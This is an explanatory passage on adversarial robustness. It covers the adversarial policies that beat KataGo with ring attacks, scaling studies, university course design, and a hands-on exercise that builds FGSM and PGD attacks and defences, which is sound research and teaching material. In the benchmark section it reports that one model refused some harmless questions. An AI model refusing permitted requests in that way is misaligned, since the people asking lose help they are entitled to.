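The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA completed 56.7% of its attempts when the researchers moved the receiving object before the task began, but only 29.2% when they moved it during the task. When they changed the camera instead, it completed only 6.3% of its attempts if the change came before the task, but 60.8% if it came during the task, possibly because the robot had already done part of the work with a normal view.

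Training on data from an earlier robustness benchmark did not clearly help with these new changes. OpenVLA-OFT+, a policy trained partly on that data, scored 59.2% under static changes and 63.8% under changes during the task. A closely related version trained only on the original tasks scored 59.3% and 64.3%.

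## Do more capable models become more robust?

The image classifiers and robot policies that did best on ordinary inputs also tended to do best after an unplanned change. An attacker who searches for a model's mistakes is harder to withstand. For example, the best programs for the board game Go play far better than any person, but researchers have still found easy ways to beat them.

### How weak play beats a superhuman program

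In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. *Beyond the Board* (2024), by the research institute FAR.AI, explains that such a program's strength depends on how many moves it evaluates during the search, a number called its visits.

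Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

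With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games but loses to human amateurs.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, while other adversary stones surround the ring from outside. The adversary can then fill the empty points beside the ring one at a time. Go players can easily teach a novice to see this danger and respond, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

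People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. KataGo therefore generally misjudges ring-shaped groups, whereas the pixel patterns that fool image classifiers are too faint for people to see.

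More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only gradually. The adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Why Go should have been an easy case

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect robustness in Go. On average, Go programs are far better than people, which is not true of most image or language models. An attacker can only make legal moves. The rules settle who has won, so a program should not have to give up ordinary strength to become robust. The defenders also knew which attack to expect.

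Self-play also looks like a form of adversarial training, since each player learns to punish the other's mistakes. In idealised versions, the players provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short of this. A program that only plays against copies of itself may seldom encounter a large ring under attack, and so never learn to evaluate one.

Restricting an attacker to legal moves may protect a Go program less than it seems to. The attacker has at most 361 choices on any turn, but a game can last for hundreds of turns, and Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. Self-play can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

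### Three attempts at a robust Go program

KataGo's developers started adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games began from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. This was enough to stop the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

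Tseng and colleagues tested two later official versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024, along with two defences of their own. The table gives the results for newly trained adversaries. They estimate that KataGo needs 64 visits to be superhuman, so every KataGo setting in the table is well above that level.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
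|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Ring, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
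| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. This brings one of the adversary's lost groups back to life. The attack took only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

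The ring attack on the December 2023 version also weakened with more search, and *Beyond the Board* reports that it won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

For their second defence, they ran nine rounds in which they retrained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds when it had enough search. But an adversary that had not taken part in these rounds, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. That attack nearly stopped working at 4,096 visits. The last adversary from the nine rounds, trained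 with 26% as much computation as KataGo, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this theory by training a new program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. A ring attack still beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

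Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but this remains untested because they did not train a strong program without it.

Almost all the successful attacks used some form of the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that this includes the attacks on the retrained KataGo and on the transformer. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a person. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings they saw in training without learning a rule that covers other rings.

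The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, particularly against programs that searched more. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually leave no new attacks to find. Their conference version, published in April 2025, again reported that no defence withstood newly trained adversaries, and no later study seems to have overturned this. KataGo has continued to develop, so the win rates may not apply to its current version.

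People can use the adversaries' tactics to beat these programs, so it is debatable whether they are still "superhuman". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he had struggled with the question. The programs are superhuman against opponents who play normally, which is what a rating measures.

### How far scaling can take an image classifier

Go programs became superhuman before anyone trained them to resist these attacks. Researchers have also asked what happens when robustness is the goal from the start and they simply add more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured this on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training. The researchers trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

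$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* stays the same. *E* depends on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. It was 0.56 for one of the best image generators tested, and the formula predicts 0.48 for perfect images.

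The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training images. The ideal network size grows roughly in proportion to the computation raised to the power 0.48, and the ideal number of images to the computation raised to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and be trained on about 11 times as many images.

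Earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger training run reached 73.71%.

When loss is converted to accuracy, the formula predicts a ceiling of about 90% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

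The ceiling is close to the human accuracy of about 90% on AutoAttack's images. The researchers interpret this as evidence that both limits come from images that no longer fit their labels. The human estimate is based on only three members of the research team, who looked at the 2,629 images that the best network got wrong. The researchers assumed that people would get all the others right. With help from GPT-4's answers, they judged 727 of the 2,629 to be invalid. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a large gap between them.

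The match between the two figures could also be partly luck. AutoAttack made the images to fool one network, and attacks on a more robust network might change more of the pictures in ways that also fool people. The formula extrapolates far beyond the experiments and covers only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different curve. There is stronger evidence that simply scaling up the 2024 method would be prohibitively expensive.

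### Scale without adversarial training

Most large vision models get no adversarial training, and engineers enlarge them for reasons other than robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether scaling makes models more robust anyway. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

The study's attacks had no norm limit and used no information about the model. They shifted the colours of an image, laid geometric patterns or other objects over it, or used existing test sets of corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. The study measured how often each succeeded.

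The average success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line for model size is

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

which gives about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion.

Larger models usually train on more images, so each of these figures includes some of the other factor's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the benefit of ten times as many images shrank to 0.46 points, while the benefit of ten times as many parameters stayed at 12.5. Data quality may matter more than quantity. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well.

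These comparisons use existing models that also differ in design and training method, so the effect of data alone is uncertain. Among versions of CLIP (a model that learns from images and their captions) with the same design, those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

Nobody searched for the most harmful change for each model, so the results are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar images than of how they would handle a determined attacker. Larger models seem to cope better with visible changes like these, but this study gives no reason to expect them to withstand attacks using projected gradient descent (PGD) without adversarial training.

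People outperformed models even when the changes were visible. Six people identified objects behind the most damaging pattern with over 93% accuracy at every strength tested. At the highest strength, the best of five models, one of which had trained on similar patterns, failed on about 13% of the images that people recognised. Zimmerli and colleagues found that such training helped with patterns of new shapes and sizes but not new colours, much as KataGo's training didn't help against new rings.

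### When extra computation helps

A model can also use more computation on each answer, by searching further or by writing out its reasoning. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that this extra computation helps most when the model is already fairly robust. They argue that reasoning can only work with what the model has recognised in the input, so if an attack has scrambled the model's internal representation of an image, further reasoning starts from incorrect information.

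They tested three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had light adversarial training in the part that processes images, and one had extensive adversarial training throughout. They used 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, with a budget of 16/255, to fool a different set of models. Each model chose among 30 labels, either immediately or after reasoning in writing.

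| Adversarial training | Original images, at once | Original images, with reasoning | Altered images, at once | Altered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On altered images, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the extensively trained one. McDonald and colleagues report that the last two gains are statistically significant and the first is not. But the first two gains differ by only six of the 200 images, so this comparison is weak support for their hypothesis.

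Two much larger models, with 72 and 90 billion parameters and no adversarial training, gained 5 points and half a point from reasoning on the altered images. Neither gain was significant at the same threshold. Their scores were low, at 18.0% and 27.5%, but they had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 30.

A more direct test changed only the image-processing part of InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. The original model gained little from thousands of extra words of reasoning on these images, but after light adversarial training of that part, the same extra reasoning helped significantly. For a photograph of a weevil, for example, the robust version's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original's mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and ended in a wrong answer.

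McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box PGD attacks on the first three models, with a very large budget of 64/255. To make the models use more computation, they repeated a correct description of the object in the prompt and told the model to trust it over the image. With no description, the attack needed 6.2 steps on average to fool the ordinary model and 25.4 to fool the extensively trained one. With five repetitions, it needed 7.4 and 63.2. The robust model gained much more, as the hypothesis predicts, but repeating the right answer is a crude substitute for reasoning. The step counts also measure the attacker's effort, and an attacker can usually run a few dozen more steps.

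The results from Go partly fit the hypothesis. Before KataGo had any training against rings, raising its visits from 4,096 to ten million cut the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. After nine rounds of retraining, raising visits from 512 to 4,096 cut the separate adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. However, the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so extra search did not eliminate the vulnerability even in a program that had trained extensively against attacks.

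### Size and reasoning time in language models

Attackers usually want a language model to break its instructions rather than mislabel something. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work by Howe and others, who found that larger language models are not consistently more robust, even though ordinary accuracy improves steadily with size. At a fixed model size, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did. Larger models benefited more from defensive training, which might eventually shift the advantage to the defender.

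Longer reasoning has had mixed effects on robustness. As McDonald and colleagues report, Zaremba and others found in 2025 that it lowered the success rate of many text attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models, in some cases to almost zero. It helped much less with altered images, where the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, and it helped less against stronger attacks. Wu and others found that longer reasoning can increase the risk when an attacker can see the reasoning or when the model acts on its own.

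These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are far more capable, but a higher score on ordinary tasks would not show that they resist attacks better.

### Easy questions, many times over

Capable models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families, each with four questions that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

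Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, a total of 16 answers. If *c*ⱼ of the six answers to question *j* are correct, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

There are 15 ways to pick four answers out of six. If one of the six is wrong, only five of those sets leave it out, so a single wrong answer lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

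| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The first five models, the best of the 18, scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% on the strict score. Part of this drop occurs because the models have 16 chances to fail. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than 70% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

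More capable models were generally more reliable, with some exceptions. Gemini 4 Neon did better than Google's larger Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6%. Kelly and colleagues attribute Opus's lower score largely to its refusal to answer some harmless questions.

About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning did little to correct them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. This resembles McDonald and colleagues' results on altered images. In both cases, reasoning may be unable to recover visual information the model missed, though Kelly and colleagues did not test that explanation.

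People answered one question from each family, once each and without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so the scores don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. People were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were least accurate.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures reliability rather than resistance to attack. It includes only three fixed variants of each original question, whereas an attacker can search through every permitted change. Its designers did look for weaknesses, keeping only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. But 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the questions were finished, so nobody had searched for questions that those models would fail.

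## How is the subject taught?

University courses differ in how much they cover attacks and unplanned changes in the data. Some teach adversarial robustness as part of AI safety, alongside accidents and rare events. Others teach it as computer security, alongside stolen models and poisoned training data, and a few treat it mainly as statistics.

### Safety, security or statistics

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its free course *Introduction to ML Safety* in 2022. The course has separate lectures on adversarial robustness and on robustness to "black swans" (unprecedented extreme events). Students also implement several robustness methods in a programming assignment. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* gives a reason to study attacks even without a human attacker. Developers often train an AI system to score well with a reward model, a second model that rates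 its outputs. This training can find outputs that the reward model rates too highly, much as an attacker's search finds images that a classifier mislabels.

Stanford's CS120, an AI safety course, gives the topic much less time. One of its 19 class meetings is a lecture on robustness and adversaries, and others cover human preferences, interpretability and governance (Stanford University, 2024). Students take weekly quizzes and complete a project, which may be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so a student could finish the course without attacking a model.

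Security courses usually begin with the attacker. Jana's (2026) Columbia course, *COMS 4995*, opens with how machine-learning security differs from traditional security and then turns to threat models. Oprea's (2025) Northeastern course, *CY 4100*, covers a taxonomy of attacks before any particular attack. Barak's (2025) Harvard course on AI safety, *CS 2881R*, combines adversarial robustness and security in the third class. According to a summary by Cakar, a student in the course, that class covered general security engineering before attacks on AI models.

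IIT Bombay's *DS606* (Bhagoji, 2026) is about systems that must work in new and unexpected conditions. Students argue for and against accepting a paper, as if they were reviewing it for a conference, which is useful practice in a field where so many published defences have failed. The recommended earlier course, Bhagoji's *Robust Machine Learning*, is more mathematical. It starts with anomaly detection and training for the worst plausible distribution, and reaches adversarial examples only in the eighth week.

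The University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026) covers both attacks and unplanned changes in six consecutive lectures on adversarial robustness, robust training, formal verification, attacks on language models, covariate shift and label shift. This order makes it easy to compare worst-case guarantees with average performance after the data change.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that machine-learning courses should include security. They surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. The association was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for both education (*p* = 0.017) and work experience (*p* = 0.035) in security. It was not significant for education (*p* = 0.101) or work experience (*p* =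 0.056) in machine learning, but with so few people, this is not good evidence that a machine-learning background makes no difference.

Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two "capture-the-flag" exercises, puzzles that reveal a code when solved. In one, students fed misleading messages to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more students thought machine learning and security were connected. But all of them had volunteered as security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and the study measured their opinions rather than what they had learned.

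### From images to language models

In 2022, a course on machine-learning security could still start with image classifiers. The second lecture of the University of Illinois' *CS 562* (2022) covered evasion attacks on classifiers, and the readings included papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues. The table shows how the balance of topics has changed since then by counting the class sessions devoted to each topic in three courses that Oprea taught at Northeastern.

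| Autumn term | Course | Evasion attacks and defences | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CY 7790 | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 | CS 7775 | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | CY 4100 | 1 | 12 |

Oprea (2021) assigned papers on adversarial training, non-robust features and randomized smoothing in *CY 7790*. In *CS 7775*, Oprea (2023) kept adversarial training and randomized smoothing but covered them in a single session. None of these papers was assigned in the 2025 course, where much of the time went to jailbreaking (getting a language model to break its safety rules) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads). The three courses have different numbers and may serve different students, so a change in audience could explain part of the shift.

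The term "adversarial robustness" has also changed meaning in some courses. Henderson's Princeton course, *COS 598A* (2025), has a week called "Adversarial Robustness and Misuse", and all nine suggested readings for it are about language models.

Some courses still teach with image classifiers. *IST 597* (2026), at Penn State, begins its unit on attacks with Goodfellow and colleagues' paper. *Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a Cornell lecture, includes an exercise on classifying CIFAR-10 images. Dartmouth's *COSC 189.40 Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning* focuses on "classical (non-generative) ML". Other courses now use images only as a brief introduction. Bhagoji's DS606 spends two sessions on evasion attacks as part of a recap and then moves to jailbreaking, while Jana assigns Szegedy and colleagues' paper one week and OpenAI's GPT-4 report the next.

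### What is gained and lost by starting with images

Image classifiers make the basic ideas easy to test. There is an exact limit on how much the attacker can change the image, the correct label is known, and a computer can count the errors. Students can compute the gradient themselves and complete a cycle of attack and defence on a small network. Certificates are also easier to teach with images, because a proof needs a precisely defined set of permitted changes.

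Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can rewrite a whole prompt or spread a request over several messages, so there is no obvious equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Someone also has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and two judges may disagree. A student who has worked only with images may think of robustness as resistance to faint pixel changes and be poorly prepared to test a chatbot or an agent that can send emails.

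Teaching with images also leaves less time for the systems many students will go on to build. But threat models, adaptive attacks and the difference between a failed attack and a proof of robustness matter for both kinds of system, so one or two sessions and a laboratory exercise on images seem worthwhile if a later exercise uses a language model. This is a judgement about the material, as none of these courses has published a comparison of what students learn from each order of topics.

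### Train a classifier and add noise

Laboratory exercises often have students attack a model and then defend it. In *AI assisted Malware Analysis* (2020), students try to get past malware detectors they built in earlier labs and then retrain the detectors on adversarial examples. Swarthmore College expects students in its 2026 seminar to reproduce a classical attack and evaluate a documented defence.

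In a good exercise for images, students train a small classifier, add random noise to its inputs, attack it, train it adversarially, and test it on blurred and noisy images. Most of the code is available in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the online tutorial that accompanied Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness* at NeurIPS 2018.

The tutorial trains a small convolutional network on MNIST digits. After ten passes through the training data, the network misclassifies 1.1% of the 10,000 test digits. Students should record this figure before they change anything, because they will compare every later result with it. They should also set aside some training images for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, instead of using the test set.

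The next step is to shift every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The error rate should hardly change, as in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments. This gives a baseline for the attack, which will also change each pixel by at most 0.1.

The comparison is fair only if the noise and the attack are the same size. Noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes about a third of the pixels by more than 0.1, so it exceeds the attacker's limit. Noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 stays within the limit but changes each pixel by only 0.05 on average.

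### Attack the classifier

Students should start with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and then use projected gradient descent (PGD). *Introduction To Adversarial Examples* (Haim, 2021), a set of Weizmann Institute lecture slides that draws on the same tutorial, gives an error rate of about 40% for a one-step attack on MNIST. In the tutorial, 20 steps of PGD raise the ordinary network's error rate to 71%. More ordinary training does not help against the attack. Between the first and last passes through the data, the error rate on unaltered digits fell from 3.1% to 1.1%, while the error rate under attack rose from 67% to 71%.

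Students should plot accuracy at several attack budgets, because testing only one can hide a mistake. The University of Idaho's *Adversarial Machine Learning Homework Assignment 1* sets this task for photographs of ten kinds of object. Students train a classifier to at least 90% accuracy, then attack it with FGSM and PGD at seven budgets from 1/255 to 80/255. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and PGD should usually reduce it more than FGSM does. If the curve is flat, or if FGSM reduces accuracy more, the code probably has an error or the attack needs more steps.

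The Idaho assignment also has students alter pictures of churches so that the classifier labels them as petrol pumps. This teaches the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. Students must also explain how a budget of 8/255 limits the change to each pixel, and "added noise" is not a sufficient answer.

Several common mistakes make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is:

- **Measuring the budget on the wrong scale.** Many networks take pixel values that have been divided by a standard deviation. *Tutorial 10*, a notebook from the University of Amsterdam, lists values of about 0.22 to 0.23 for ImageNet. A student who applies 8/255 after this division changes the original pixels by less than 2/255.
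- **Taking steps that are too small.** Twenty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.02, only a fifth of a budget of 0.1.
- **Leaving the network in training mode.** Dropout then stays on during the test, which changes the answers and makes the gradients noisy. The Amsterdam notebook puts the network in evaluation mode before the attack.
- **Allowing impossible pixel values.** The tutorial's code has this fault. It can lower a black pixel from 0 to −0.1, which no image file can store, so its attack is slightly too generous to the attacker.
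- **Testing too few images.** The Idaho assignment uses the first 200 test images. If accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If the files are sorted by class, the first 200 may also all show the same kind of object.

### Train it adversarially and attack it again

The tutorial then trains a new network of the same design on PGD examples. The table gives the new network's error rates on the test digits.

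| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 0.9% |
| FGSM | 2.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps, as in training | 2.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 2.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps, random start | 2.8% |

The main lesson of this step should be the large drop from 71% to 2.8%. The small improvement on unaltered digits could mislead students because, according to the tutorial, it is specific to MNIST. Repeating the exercise on CIFAR-10 would probably show the usual loss of standard accuracy.

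One serious mistake is to test the new network on adversarial examples made for the old one. That measures only whether the attack transfers. A white-box test requires generating new examples using the new network's gradients.

Another mistake is to test a model only against the attack used in training. *Machine Learning Safety* (2026), a student's account of a course competition, reports that the robust models kept about 57% to 67% accuracy under standard PGD, and about 56% when the attack had several random starts. Attacks that used momentum or targeted several wrong labels in turn lowered accuracy to about 30%. A student who had run only the standard attack would have reported roughly twice the models' accuracy under these stronger attacks.

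Even experienced teachers can make mistakes in these checks. The tutorial includes a test that is supposed to use smaller steps, but the code sets the step to 0.05, five times the usual 0.01. The network withstood that attack, with an error rate of 2.8%, but this doesn't show whether it would withstand one with smaller steps. A test with steps of 0.0025 would need at least 80 of them to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Students should print the attack's settings beside each result.

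Some assignments let students choose a defence. *Training robust neural networks*, an assignment by Negrevergne and Vérine at Paris Dauphine, covers both adversarial training and networks that make random choices. Students who pick a random defence need to attack it using the gradient averaged over many of those random choices, as Athalye and colleagues did.

### Test it on blurred and noisy images

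The last step compares the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images with blur or random noise that wasn't designed to fool them. Students should apply each type of change to the test digits at several strengths and plot each network's accuracy for each type. On MNIST, mild blur may leave both networks almost perfect, so students need to increase the strength until at least one network starts to fail.

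The adversarially trained network will probably cope well with noise close to its training budget. Its performance on blur is harder to predict, because blur can turn a white pixel at the edge of a pen stroke grey, changing its value by 0.5, five times the training budget.

Students often report accuracy on altered images as robust accuracy, although nobody searched for the worst change to each image. They may also add blurred images to the training set and then test on the same blur, which shows only that the network has learned that blur. A fairer test uses a type of change, such as motion blur, that was left out of training.
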